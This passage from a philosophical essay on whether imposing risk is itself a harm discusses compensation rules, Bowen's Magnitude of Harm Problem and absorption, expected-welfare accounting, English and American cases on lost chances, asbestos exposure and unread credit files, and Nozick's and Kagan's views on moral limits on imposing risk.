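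In the 1997 article, McCarthy describes two ways of compensating someone for a risk. Suppose you impose a one in ten risk of a $100 loss on a man who cares only about the average result. Under the *Direct Payment Rule*, you give him $10 immediately. Under the *Natural Lottery Rule*, you pay him $100 if he suffers the loss and nothing if he doesn't. McCarthy thinks that a reliable promise to follow the second rule fully compensates the man for the risk, since he will end up no worse off whether or not the loss occurs. On this view, careless drivers would not have to pay every pedestrian they put at risk.

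McCarthy argues that the Natural Lottery Rule should cover most risks because it is much easier to follow. With a risk of one in 10,000, people would have to pay 10,000 times as often under the Direct Payment Rule. They would also have to work out who had endangered whom, and by how much. So McCarthy can hold that everybody has a right against risk without expecting people to pay after every near miss. His argument also suits people who deny that risk is a harm, but Finkelstein would say that a man who escapes the loss is still worse off for having been at risk, and he receives nothing for that under the Natural Lottery Rule.

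Roulette is an awkward case for the rule. Target couldn't have collected any money if she had died, so a promise to compensate her for her death would have been worthless to her and can't have compensated her for the risk. McCarthy does believe that in a few cases people owe compensation merely for imposing a risk, and risks of death look like good candidates.

Basing liability on risk has the attraction of reducing the role of luck. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (2005) defends McCarthy's approach against objections from Perry and the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, and suggests that it seems arbitrary for the law to treat two equally negligent people differently because only one of them happened to cause damage. Negligence law does this when it requires actual damage.

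But there are limits to how far one can ignore the outcome, as Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, shows with an example about falling aircraft parts. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He is one of ten million people who each have a one in a million chance of being seriously injured by debris during their lives. Full compensation for such an injury would be $500,000, so the value of the risk to each person is

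$500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.50.

A piece of debris takes off Jeb's left arm. If everyone under the flight path has already received fifty cents, a contractualist who judges principles only by people's prospects beforehand seems to have no reason to give Jeb anything more. On this view, fifty cents for everybody is worth as much as a promise of $500,000 to anyone who gets hurt. Endörfer calls this result callous, and that seems right.

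Endörfer is arguing against contractualists such as Kumar, who has said that a principle allowing air travel should give the injured a claim to compensation. They could reply that we have a general duty to help people in trouble. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only a tourniquet and a lift to the hospital, Jeb is still far worse off than he needed to be. If it covers the whole $500,000, these contractualists lose an advantage over rivals who judge principles by what will happen to the unlucky few. Those rivals seemed committed to banning air travel, but they could allow it too if the victims were certain to get that much help.

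The example is also a problem for McCarthy, who prefers the Natural Lottery Rule mainly because it is cheaper to run. If an airline knew the odds and could easily credit fifty cents to each of ten million accounts, much of that advantage would disappear, but fifty cents would still be a ridiculous amount to offer Jeb for his arm.

Jeb's claim doesn't depend on anyone having wronged him. On the view Endörfer is criticising, the airline was allowed to fly over his field, but most people would still want him to be compensated. Shooter, by contrast, clearly wronged Target but caused her no loss to compensate. It seems that how much money people owe depends mostly on the harm they cause, while whether they have wronged somebody depends on the risk they impose.

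Shooter could not have made the game acceptable by offering to pay compensation, either. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people aim a six-chambered gun loaded with five rounds at anyone's legs and pull the trigger once, as long as they fully compensate whoever they hit. Nobody would accept such a rule, however generous the payments. Target can reasonably demand that Shooter apologize and get rid of the gun, but neither demand is for compensation for something she lost.

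## Whether harm from risk adds to harm from the outcome

Jeb lived under a flight path for years, at risk of losing an arm to falling debris, before he lost one. If being at risk is itself a harm, he seems to have suffered two harms, while his neighbours who weren't hit suffered only one. The extra harm would be negligible if the risk were one in a million, but with a higher risk it is harder to say how the two harms combine.

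Bowen turns this into an objection, which he calls the *Magnitude of Harm Problem*, to every account of risk harm. In his example, a woman called Threatener puts two people, here called Nora and Omar, at risk of the same electrocution. Nora's risk is 0.5 and Omar's is 0.25.

If risk is harmful, a greater risk of the same injury should be a greater harm. For illustration, Bowen counts the electrocution as 100 units of harm and multiplies by the probability, so the risk harm is 50 for Nora and 25 for Omar. If neither of them gets a shock, Nora has suffered the greater harm, as a believer in risk harm would expect. But suppose the current hits them both. Adding the two kinds of harm together gives

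Nora: 50 + 100 = 150

Omar: 25 + 100 = 125.

Since Nora and Omar have the same injuries, it seems wrong to say that Nora has suffered more harm. Bowen notes that Finkelstein and Placani, who both believe in risk harm, share this reaction to similar cases. If she had suffered more harm, and compensation is proportional to harm, Threatener would owe her more than Omar, which is odd. The view is odder still when the risk comes from a thunderstorm. If lightning injures two people equally, hardly anyone would say that the one who had been more likely to be struck was harmed more.

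The same arithmetic can give someone with a lesser injury as much total harm as someone with a greater one. Suppose a third person had a two in three chance of an injury worth 75, and suffered it. Her risk harm is 50, which brings her total to 125. Omar's total is the same, although her injury is only three-quarters as bad as his.

One might reply that people who say Nora and Omar suffered the same harm are thinking only of the electrocution. Bowen responds that even when we ask explicitly about harm all things considered, Nora still doesn't seem to have suffered more. He allows that Threatener may have *wronged* Nora more.

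### Absorption

Finkelstein replies that the risk harm is "absorbed into the loss in welfare if the risk actually materializes". If Nora and Omar escape, they still have risk harms of 50 and 25. If the current hits them, each suffers a total harm of 100. Bowen calls this the *Absorption Solution*.

Placani also holds that the harm of being at risk does not add to the harm of the outcome, and explains this with her metaphor of risk as a seed-harm. A plant includes the seed it grew from, so nobody counts the seed separately. She thinks a broken limb likewise includes the risk that led to it, and that someone who breaks a limb after being at risk is no worse off than someone who breaks one without any earlier harm.

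The metaphor describes absorption without explaining it. A deposit on a house is a more useful comparison. A buyer who puts down 50 on a house priced at 100 owes only another 50 on completion, because under the contract the deposit counts towards the price. Bowen's first objection is that nothing seems to do for risk what the contract does for the deposit. If being at risk was bad for Nora in its own right, it is unclear why it should stop adding to her losses once the current hits her.

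Someone might answer that the probability was really 1 all along for both Omar and Nora, since the current did hit them. Bowen points out that the probability for anyone who escapes would then have been 0, so they would have suffered no risk harm.

His second objection is that, on the Absorption Solution, the same electrocution does more harm to Omar than to Nora. Nora ends up with a harm of 100 if the current hits her and 50 if it doesn't, so the electrocution makes a difference of 50 to her. Omar ends up with 100 if it hits him and 25 if it doesn't, a difference of 75. But how bad the electrocution is shouldn't depend on how likely it was.

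Suppose a bystander can save only one of them just before the current arrives. The Absorption Solution implies that she would do more good by saving Omar, because Nora has already suffered half of her harm, which rescue would not undo. It is hard to believe that Omar has the better claim to rescue because he was in less danger a moment earlier.

Bowen considers a reply based on *pre-emption*, where one harm occurs before another can. If Ann shoots a woman whom Anna would otherwise have shot, Ann seems to harm her, even though the woman would have been no better off if Ann hadn't fired. Likewise, the electrocution might harm Nora by 100, even though it leaves her only 50 worse off than she would otherwise have been. This may justify calling the electrocution a harm of 100, but it doesn't help the bystander, who wants to know how much difference a rescue would make.

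### Following expected welfare over time

Anyone who identifies the risk harm with a fall in expected welfare, the probability-weighted average of how well a person's life might go, can explain absorption better. Expected welfare changes when the risk begins and again when the outcome becomes known, and both changes should be counted.

When Threatener exposes Nora to a 0.5 risk of losing 100, Nora's expected welfare falls by 50. If the current hits her, the loss becomes certain, and her expected welfare falls by the remaining 50. If she escapes, it rises by 50, back to where it started. Omar's expected welfare first falls by 25, then either falls by another 75 or rises by 25.

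| | At exposure | If the current hits | Total | If the current misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (risk 0.5) | −50 | −50 | −100 | +50 | 0 |
| Omar (risk 0.25) | −25 | −75 | −100 | +25 | 0 |

This holds for any probability p. The total loss is

100p + 100(1 − p) = 100

for someone who suffers the electrocution, and

100p − 100p = 0

for someone who escapes it.

So absorption needs no special rule. The fall at exposure is the first part of a total loss of 100, and the less likely the electrocution was, the more is left to lose when it happens. Similarly, if investors half expect a drug trial to fail, the company's shares will fall before the result comes out, and will fall less on the day than if the failure had been a complete surprise.

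The figures of 50 and 75 from Bowen's second objection are also in the table, but they no longer cause a problem. They measure how far each person falls from a position that was already worse than before. The difference the electrocution makes is the difference between being electrocuted and escaping, which is 100 for both people, so the bystander has equally good reason to save either.

The accounts also deal with a worry about infinite regress, which Placani takes from Finkelstein. Before breaking a leg, a person may face a long series of increasing risks of breaking it. If each risk were a separate harm, the total harm could grow without limit. Suppose the risk rises from zero to 0.25, 0.5 and then 0.9 before the leg breaks, and the break lowers welfare by 100. Counting each stage in full gives 25 + 50 + 90 + 100 = 265. But expected welfare falls by only 25, 25, 40 and 10, which totals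 100. Dividing the rise in risk into more stages produces more, smaller falls with the same total.

### The person who escapes

The last column of the table shows a problem for the expected-welfare accounts. On these accounts, if Nora escapes, she gets back everything she lost at exposure, so she has lost nothing over her whole life. The ex post view has the same implication, which Finkelstein rejects. In a passage that Adler quotes, she writes that the harm of exposure "does not evaporate the moment it is clear no outcome harm will result".

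Finkelstein needs the harm of risk to count towards the harm of the outcome if the outcome occurs, and to remain a loss if it doesn't. Some deposits work this way, counting towards the price if the sale goes through and being forfeited if it doesn't. But Nora's loss of expected welfare is like a refundable deposit, because her expected welfare has to go back up once the danger has passed.

If Nora's risk harm equals the fall in her expected welfare and she never gets it back, the harm has to be 100, which makes escaping as bad for her as the electrocution. The original figure of 50 assumes that she loses nothing if she escapes. If she instead keeps a loss of 50, she had an even chance of losing 100 and an even chance of losing 50, so her expected welfare fell by 75. But then she must keep a loss of 75 when she escapes, which makes the fall 87.5, and so on towards 100. The same happens with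 Omar, though it takes more steps.

We could stop this by using Placani's distinction between the harm of risking and the harm risked, and counting only the electrocution when we calculate the 50. But 50 is then no longer the full fall in Nora's expected welfare, so we need another reason to think she has lost 50.

A case from the legal scholar Leo Katz, which Adler and colleagues describe, fits the refundable version better. An assassin has fired at his target and missed, and is about to fire again. Before he fires, the second shot seems as bad as the first. But if it also misses, two misses don't seem appreciably worse than one. Katz is interested in how our judgements change once we know the outcome. The target's expected welfare changes in the same way, falling before each shot and recovering after each miss. If the harm from each risk lasted after a miss, two misses should harm the target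 about twice as much as one.

Stefánsson's view is that Beth begins to harm Adam when she starts the bingo machine, which raises a similar question. He doesn't say what happens to the harm when the balls stop and the probability of a shot returns to zero. If Adam recovers what he lost, he finishes the day no worse off than if Beth had stayed at home. If he doesn't, some part of the loss must be something other than the probability, which is now gone.

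### Losses that stay lost

The other accounts of risk harm do identify a different loss, and it isn't reversed when the danger ends. If Nora wanted not to be at risk, it will always be true that she didn't get what she wanted. If Threatener insulted her, a faulty switch doesn't undo the insult. These accounts avoid the ex post verdict on people who escape the danger, but they have no obvious way to deny that people who don't escape also suffer this loss.

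Frustrated desires come closest to being a harm from risk that the harm from the outcome could absorb. Most people want to avoid the risk of a shock only because they want to avoid the shock, and Bowen grants that such a desire might stop mattering once the shock has come. But he argues that frustrating it wasn't a harm in the first place. If Nora wants safety for its own sake, frustrating that desire may be a harm, but there is no reason for the harm of the electrocution to absorb it, because she had two separate wishes and neither was fulfilled.

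On the dignity account, Placani could say that Threatener insults Nora only once, and that the electrocution completes the insult without adding a new one. Bowen replies that a greater risk is presumably a greater insult, and that the insult is the same size whether or not the current hits. Nora then suffers a greater indignity than Omar on top of the same injuries, so her total harm is again greater than his. The seed metaphor also doesn't suit this account well, since an insult is not an early stage of a burn.

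If the harm of risk is the loss of safe options, the totals depend on how that loss varies with the risk. Oberdiek thinks that danger takes an option away by making it unacceptable, and a path with a 0.25 chance of electrocution may be just as unacceptable as one with a 0.5 chance. Nora and Omar could then have lost the same option and have equal totals. But the problem returns if we compare Nora with someone who suffered the same electrocution at odds of one in a million, because that person's path was as safe as any path can be.

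Security seems to vary directly with the risk, and Bowen says that views that count security as part of well-being face the same problem. Lazar accepts something very like the conclusion that Bowen finds absurd, since he thinks that riskier killings of innocent people are worse, partly for the sake of the victim's security. Lazar (2015) argues that this view helps explain why, in war, killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. Some soldiers are innocent, but someone who shoots a civilian is almost always more likely to be killing an innocent person than someone who shoots a soldier.

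It is easier to agree with him about the killings than about the harm. Suppose an innocent civilian and an innocent conscript are the same age and die in the same way. One can think that killing the civilian was the greater wrong without thinking that the civilian lost more by dying. Since Bowen already allows that one victim may suffer the greater wrong, only a claim about what each victim lost would count against Bowen's view.

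### How implausible unequal totals are

People often suffer different amounts of harm from the same injury. If one man breaks his leg in an accidental fall and another breaks his when his brother pushes him downstairs out of spite, many would say that the second man suffered more harm because he was also betrayed. So unequal totals are not absurd when the extra loss is an indignity, and Placani could have accepted them instead of borrowing the Absorption Solution.

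The lightning case is much harder to accept. It involves no insult, so any extra harm to one victim would have to come from the danger alone. Accounts that treat safety as something people want, or as part of their well-being, seem to imply that the victim in greater danger suffered more harm, and Bowen's objection is strong against them.

It is not completely independent evidence, though, because someone who already believes that an unnoticed danger harmed Target when no bullet fired has little reason to be surprised that it also harmed Nora. Bowen adds that we ordinarily speak of a risk of harm, not a risk of *more* harm, but Placani accepts that what she calls risking makes more harm likely. The objection is most difficult for people who, like Placani and Finkelstein, share the intuition that the totals are equal.

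Totals of 150 and 125 look absurd partly because the risk harms in Bowen's illustration are so large. If being at risk harmed Nora by 2 units and Omar by 1, their totals would be 102 and 101, and few people could be confident that those totals were wrong. But then a one in six chance of a much worse injury would presumably also be a small harm, too small to explain why Target has such a stringent right that Shooter not play roulette with her, or why a visitor may break Shooter's wrist to stop the game.

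## How courts treat exposure that has injured no one

Suppose Nora escapes the electrocution and sues Threatener for negligence. In England or the United States she would almost certainly lose, because a negligence claim requires *damage*, meaning an injury or loss that the law recognises. This result is consistent with the ex post view but does not prove it, because a court can refuse compensation for a risk without denying that the risk is a harm. The court also has to consider what people can prove and how many others would sue.

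Negligence has required harm since the tort began. Adar and Perry trace the requirement to English law reports from the early nineteenth century, which describe defendants who acted so carelessly that harm followed. American courts now usually require a plaintiff to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. One federal court considered whether a pedestrian has a claim against every driver who might hit him, and said he does not. A pedestrian therefore has no negligence claim against a drunk driver who swerves past without hitting him.

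Negligence requires damage, but some other civil wrongs do not. Someone who walks across your field without permission commits a trespass even if he leaves no trace, and a court can award you a token sum. Baroness Hale explains the requirement for negligence in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a decision of the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. She says that criminal law exists to punish and deter, while tort law exists to compensate, so it is never enough to show that a defendant was careless. This reasoning explains why compensation requires a loss, but it doesn't settle what counts as a loss.

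### Patients who lost a chance of recovery

In *Hotson v. East Berkshire* (1987), a boy fell out of a tree and broke his hip. The hospital missed the fracture for five days, and the joint suffered permanent damage. The trial judge found that the fall had probably made this damage inevitable, but that prompt treatment would have had a 25% chance of saving the joint. He awarded damages for the loss of that chance, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

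The House of Lords unanimously reversed the award. Whether enough blood vessels had survived the fall was a question about the past, and courts decide such questions on the *balance of probabilities*, treating whatever is more likely than not as certain. Too few vessels had probably survived, so the court treated the boy as having no chance left for the hospital to take away. It therefore didn't have to decide whether losing a real chance is damage.

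Malcolm Gregg's doctor negligently told him that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and his treatment started nine months late. The delay cut his chance of surviving for ten years free of disease from 42% to 25%. Even with prompt treatment, he probably would not have survived that long, so he couldn't show that the delay had deprived him of that outcome. He claimed for the reduction in his chances instead, and lost by three votes to two.

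Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought that losing a 45% prospect of recovery was as real a loss as losing a 55% prospect. Under the existing rule, a patient gets full damages for losing the 55% prospect but nothing for losing the 45% prospect. He would have treated the lost chance as damage in its own right, which is about as close as a senior English judge has come to the risk harm thesis.

Lord Hoffmann answered him with an argument much like Stephen Perry's. The law assumes that everything has a determinate cause, even if nobody knows what it is. Something had settled how Gregg's disease would progress, and the outcome wasn't random just because doctors couldn't identify the cause. On this view, the figures of 42% and 25% describe groups of patients, and a court deals with its ignorance about one patient by applying the burden of proof.

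Nicholls agreed that statistics can't show whether Gregg belonged with the 42% or the 58%, and even said that the argument against paying for a "statistical chance" had "impeccable logic". He still rejected that argument, because statistics may be the only evidence of what a patient lost through a doctor's carelessness. That is a reason to use statistics in court, but it doesn't show that a lower percentage is itself a loss.

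Of 100 patients in Gregg's position, 42 would survive with prompt treatment and 25 with late treatment. If the delay helps nobody, then 17 of the 75 who don't survive late treatment would have survived with prompt treatment, and the other 58 would not have survived either way. The chance that the delay made the difference for any one of the 75 is therefore 17/75, or about 23%. Under the ordinary rule all 75 would lose in court, although the delay certainly killed 17 of them or damaged their health.

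Suppose each lost survival is worth £100,000, so the delay did £1.7 million of damage. A court could divide this among the 75 patients who didn't survive, at about £22,700 each, or among all 100 patients, including the 25 who recovered, at £17,000 each. Someone who thinks that only bad outcomes harm people can support the first scheme as a rough way of paying unidentifiable victims. The second makes sense only if a reduced chance of survival was a loss even to those who recovered.

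Gregg was still alive when the House of Lords gave judgment, and his prospects looked good. Lord Phillips thought the delay had probably made his cure more painful rather than preventing it. He voted against Gregg partly for that reason, but said there might be a case for proportional damages where the bad outcome had already happened. Hale also noted that Gregg had been among the minority of patients who did well at every stage.

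Her main reason for refusing was practical. If damages for a lost leg are £100,000, a patient whose doctor negligently deprives him of a 90% chance of keeping it gets the full amount under current law. If the law compensated lost chances instead, he would get £90,000, while a patient who lost a 20% chance would get £20,000 rather than nothing. If claimants could choose whichever approach suited them, doctors would nearly always have to pay something. Hoffmann likewise thought such a large change, with its consequences for insurers and the National Health Service, was a matter for Parliament.

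English courts award damages for some lost chances. In 1911 a woman won damages because the organiser of a beauty competition had deprived her of the chance to be one of the winners, and a solicitor who misses a deadline may have to compensate his client for the lost chance of winning a lawsuit. Hoffmann suggested that a chance of money can be like property, as a lottery ticket is. Another explanation is that nobody could ever find out whether the woman would have won. If the judges had left sealed scores showing that she would have come last, she probably would not have received much.

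Many American courts do compensate patients for lost chances. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer, and the patient died. The jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began and valued the full loss from his death at $875,000. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award for the lost chance of

0.375 × $875,000 = $328,125.

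The court treated the lost chance as the injury, but it didn't decide whether a patient could recover if the feared outcome hadn't happened. Someone who thinks risk is itself a harm needs a ruling that such a patient could recover. Adar and Perry also report a rival interpretation of these awards, in which the court is compensating for the death and has only relaxed the rules for proving its cause.

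### Workers who breathed asbestos

Michael Buckley repaired pipes under Grand Central Terminal in New York, and for three years he spent about an hour of each working day in asbestos dust. When he sued his employer, a railroad, he didn't have cancer or any other illness, and his regular check-ups had found nothing. One of his experts put his added risk of death at 1% to 5%, and another put it at 1% to 3%. The railroad admitted negligence.

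In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court considered two claims by a railroad worker under a federal law that lets such workers recover for an "injury". Buckley sought damages for his fear of cancer and for the cost of future check-ups, which came to $34,200 ($950 a year for 36 years). He didn't seek damages for the added risk itself.

All nine justices rejected the claim for distress. Seven held that a worker couldn't recover for such distress until he showed symptoms of a disease. The other two thought that breathing the dust was enough contact to support a claim, but that Buckley hadn't produced objective evidence of severe distress.

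The majority worried that genuine distress would be hard to tell from exaggeration and that many people could make the same claim, though it never suggested that fear of cancer is harmless. It cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. Paying all of them for their fear might leave less money for those who later fell ill. The court said it didn't have the answers to these questions, but thought concerns like these had led other courts to refuse such claims.

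The U.S. Supreme Court also refused to award the medical costs, though more cautiously. Several state courts had allowed people without symptoms to recover the cost of *medical monitoring* (extra tests to catch a disease early), but had often preferred a supervised fund to a lump sum. The Court rejected an unrestricted right to a lump sum and left open whether a narrower rule might be acceptable. It pointed out that other sources, such as employers or insurers, might already pay for the tests.

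Justice Ginsburg would have allowed Buckley's claim for the cost of extra medical tests. She identified the injury as the burden of paying for them, and added that a worker whose employer provided the tests would have no claim. So even the opinion most favourable to Buckley didn't treat the 1% to 5% risk as the injury. The majority said that he had "suffered wrong at the hands of a negligent employer". It apparently accepted that a person can suffer a wrong for which negligence law gives him no damages.

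State courts have continued to disagree about monitoring. A U.S. Department of Justice brief cites a 2001 Alabama decision that relied on Buckley's case to reject monitoring costs where there was no injury or illness. Oregon's highest court came closer to ruling on risk itself in 2008, in a smoker's suit against a tobacco company over her increased risk of lung cancer. According to Adar and Perry, the court held that a threat of future physical harm isn't the actual loss that negligence requires. The court didn't need a theory of well-being to reach this conclusion about negligence.

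### Misleading files that nobody read

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) comes closer to pure risk than Buckley's case, though it wasn't a negligence case. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It sent misleading reports about 1,853 class members to businesses, while the files of the other 6,332 stayed inside the company during the period at issue.

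Federal courts can hear a claim only from someone with a *concrete* injury, a requirement that judges derive from the Constitution. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the 1,853 people whose files TransUnion had sent out had suffered such an injury, but that the other 6,332 could not claim damages for the risk that theirs might have been sent out too. The majority compared this second group to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, and who in its view has no reason to sue.

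This comes much closer to denying that risk is a harm than anything in Buckley's case. The court said that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify an injunction, an order to stop the danger, but that an unrealised risk can't by itself justify damages. It therefore assessed risk ex ante for injunctions and ex post for damages. It left open the possibility of damages if the exposure had caused a separate harm, such as distress, but most of the 6,332 hadn't shown that they even knew about the files.

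The dissenters thought that someone whose private rights have been violated should be able to sue without showing a further injury. They therefore disagreed with the majority largely about whether a wrong alone is enough to sue. Neither side had to claim that the unread files had made anyone worse off.

The distinction matters after a data breach. If hackers copy a woman's bank details and never use them, she may still spend hours checking her account or pay for a monitoring service. These losses are easier to present as an injury than the risk of fraud is, but a court still has to decide whether the danger was serious enough to justify her response. Like the shopkeeper's higher insurance bill, they result from what people believe about the danger.

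### Suing over a risk without calling it a harm

Adar and Perry want courts to drop the damage requirement. They don't think risk is a harm, and they call the idea that exposure alone makes someone worse off "highly dubious". They propose letting people sue for a foreseeable and unreasonable risk because, in their view, creating one is already a wrong.

Some critics argue that the present law is incoherent. A driver breaches her duty of care as soon as she drives carelessly, before any injury occurs. If the breach is a wrong, they say, the person she endangered should have a remedy straight away. If it isn't a wrong until someone gets hurt, it is misleading to say that the driver had a duty to take care.

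The law can require people to drive carefully while letting only those who have been hurt sue, so the lack of a claim doesn't seem to show that no duty was broken. Similarly, a landlord can forbid candles and charge tenants only for burns to the carpet. A tenant who lights a candle without burning anything has still broken the rule, even though the landlord doesn't pursue it. Adar and Perry have a better argument when they point out that people can sue for trespass and breach of contract without having suffered a loss, since this shows that the damage requirement is a choice.

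Adar and Perry's proposal would still limit ordinary compensation to people who have suffered a loss. The main new remedy would be an injunction. Courts now grant one against a future injury only if the injury is highly probable, and Adar and Perry found no American law review article that discusses injunctions in negligence claims. Under their proposal, Buckley could have asked a judge to order the railroad to protect him while he was still working in the dust.

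For risks that have passed, a court could award a token sum to recognise the wrong, or punitive damages if the defendant's conduct was outrageous. It could also make the defendant hand over what he saved by not taking precautions. More tentatively, Adar and Perry suggest *risk-based damages*, equal to the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. The aim would be to deter people from creating risks, not to compensate for a loss.

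One objection is that people would then pay too much for the risks they create. Suppose a factory creates a 1% risk of a $1 million injury, so the expected harm is $10,000. If the factory has to pay $10,000 for the risk and another $1 million if the injury happens, its expected bill is $20,000. If the first payment counts towards the second, as on Finkelstein's absorption view, the expected bill is

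0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $10,000 = $19,900,

which is hardly any better. Adar and Perry reply that a factory can avoid the whole bill by taking reasonable care, so a larger bill shouldn't make it take more care than that. But they concede that courts sometimes find careful people negligent, and then the larger bill would encourage excessive caution. They suggest relying on injunctions, or letting each person sue either for the risk or for the injury, but not both. The latter would be harsh on a worker who took a small payment for his exposure and developed cancer ten years later.

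Another objection is that the reform would allow too many claims, since about a hundred people bear a 1% risk for every one who gets hurt. Adar and Perry answer that few would sue, because most people never learn of the risks that others impose on them, and those who do often won't think a lawsuit is worth the trouble. This is probably true, but it means that the reform would do little about pure risk, because most people in Target's position wouldn't know they could sue.

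The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky have also suggested that people need a buffer zone in which they can act without constant fear of being sued. Adar and Perry think the law already protects this freedom by allowing reasonable risks. Their reply fairly answers the concern about what people may do, but it does less to address the burden of defending one's driving in court after every near miss.

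By contrast, Bnefsi's *Ways to Reform the Law* (2023) proposes a new tort based on the claim that risk can be a harm. The tort would cover the "infliction of precarity", which means putting someone at a persistent, heightened risk. Three years of breathing asbestos dust might well qualify, but a single trigger pull probably wouldn't. Bnefsi argues that precarity makes people worse off by reducing their capacity to secure their lives against harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Like other appeals to security, this account has to explain why a person who never notices her insecurity and never suffers from it has had a worse life.

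### Punishing people who endanger others

Criminal law can punish someone for imposing a risk without settling whether the risk is itself a harm. In New York, for instance, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury to someone else. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or even frightened. The police can also arrest a drunk driver even though the person she nearly hit can't sue her for the near miss.

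Laws that punish people for endangering others are consistent with the view that risk is itself a harm, but they don't prove it. A state can forbid Russian roulette simply to prevent deaths. Criminal law also punishes some attempts that never put anyone in danger, so the fact that an act is punished doesn't show that the victim lost something.

Criminal law's merger doctrine resembles absorption. As Bnefsi explains, a court that convicts someone of a completed crime can't also punish him for attempting it. Bnefsi would drop this rule for murder, so that a killer faced punishment for both the attempt and the killing. Even if the law counted two crimes, the victim wouldn't necessarily have suffered two harms.

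### What the law can show about harm

The law does not compensate every harm. Years of fear can make a life worse, but Buckley recovered nothing for his, although a worker with an asbestos-related disease could recover for similar fear. A person can also win a lawsuit without having been harmed, as the owner of the undamaged field can. Whether courts award damages for a risk therefore doesn't settle whether the risk is a harm.

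The rules also change for reasons unrelated to how well anyone's life is going. If Parliament had passed a law in 2006 compensating patients for lost chances, later patients in Gregg's position would have had a claim that he lacked, but it would be absurd to conclude that the same delay harmed them and not him.

Legal practice may give some indirect evidence about whether risk is itself a harm, because plaintiffs and their lawyers have a strong incentive to identify every loss they can. At the US Department of Transportation's current figure of $14.2 million for a statistical life, an added 1% risk of death would be worth $142,000, about four times what Buckley asked for to cover his check-ups. He sought only that cost and damages for his fear, not compensation for the risk itself. But a lawyer who expects a court to throw out a claim has good reason not to make it, even if she thinks her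 client was harmed.

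## What each view implies for moral limits on imposing risk

Someone who is about to drive to work or open a quarry needs to know whether she may impose the risk at all, whereas courts mostly deal with a risk afterwards, when the main question is who should pay. Many philosophers think whether she may impose it depends partly on *constraints*, which are moral limits on what people may do to a person even when breaking them would do more good overall. The usual example is that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Constraints are easiest to state for acts that are certain to hurt someone, but most of the acts people have to decide about carry only a risk of harm.

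### Nozick on crossing a boundary

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her. Hitting her without her consent crosses it. He asks how probable a crossing must be before the risky act itself violates her rights. The answer matters to his defence of the state because he wants to know whether a private protection agency may stop outsiders from using unreliable methods to punish its clients. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this defence fails at every step, but anyone who believes in rights still has to answer the question about risk.

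Nozick first considers a system in which people may cross any boundary if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off. One problem is that the victim gets only the lowest price she would have accepted. Suppose a film crew would pay up to $500 to use a woman's garden for a day, and she would accept $200 or more. If they bargained, they would probably settle in between. If the crew may walk in without asking and compensate her, she gets $200 and the crew keeps all the gain.

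The other main problem is fear. Suppose a stranger tells a man that he might break the man's arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does. Even if $2,000 fully covers a broken arm, the man will spend the month jumping at noises. The stranger could pay him for the fear too, but allowing such assaults would also frighten people who are never attacked, and nobody would owe them anything. Nozick concludes that this justifies prohibiting acts that people would fear even if they expected full compensation.

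This argument gives the ex post view a reason to forbid Shooter's game even if the risk to Target was not itself a harm. Target wasn't afraid, but if people were free to play Russian roulette on sleeping people, everyone would go to bed afraid, and that fear would be a harm.

But many risks are too small to frighten anyone. Nozick considers a single cutoff for these, so that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to her reaches a certain level. The trouble is where to set the level. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, which suggests a cutoff of one penny. For illustration, put the badness of a death at $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure. The expected harm then reaches a penny when the risk of death is

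$0.01 ÷ $14,200,000 ≈ 1 in 1.4 billion.

Thomson's driver, who imposes a one in ten million risk on a pedestrian, would exceed this limit by a factor of about 140. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to set the limit anywhere else.

Nozick lists three possible policies for a risky act. Society could forbid it, allow it if the agent compensates anyone actually hurt, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone exposed. He thinks the third is plausible if exposure is itself a boundary crossing, perhaps because it frightens people. The risk harm thesis would extend that reasoning to people who never find out they were exposed. He also partly answers the objection that compensation is useless to the dead. A person could sell a company the right to any compensation her estate would receive if someone killed her, and spend the money while alive.

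He thinks the compensation should sometimes go the other way. A man with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If his neighbours protect themselves by forbidding him to drive, they should compensate him for the serious disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. People who stop Shooter's game would owe her nothing because, unlike driving, it isn't an ordinary and important part of people's lives.

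### The problem of paralysis

Shelly Kagan raised a similar difficulty for the constraint against harming. As Maheshwari explains, Kagan argues that the constraint must forbid some acts that merely risk harm, as well as acts that cause it. But nearly every act carries some risk. Smith gives the example of making toast, which could start a fire that kills a neighbour. If the constraint forbids every risk of harm, it forbids driving and almost everything else people do. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff discuss a version of the problem about rights. If each of us has a right not to be put at risk, virtually everything anyone does infringes somebody's right.

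One possible reply is that an act breaks the constraint only if it actually harms someone. A careful driver who hits a child would then break it, while a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone would not. Neither could have known this when setting out. Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, objects that if we can't use a moral theory to judge an action until the action is over, it is not a theory of action.

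If risk is a harm, the constraint against harming already covers Shooter. But it may also cover the person making toast, so anyone who holds this view has to explain why people are allowed to inflict these small harms. Their size alone doesn't justify them, because it is wrong to pinch a stranger's arm for fun, however lightly.

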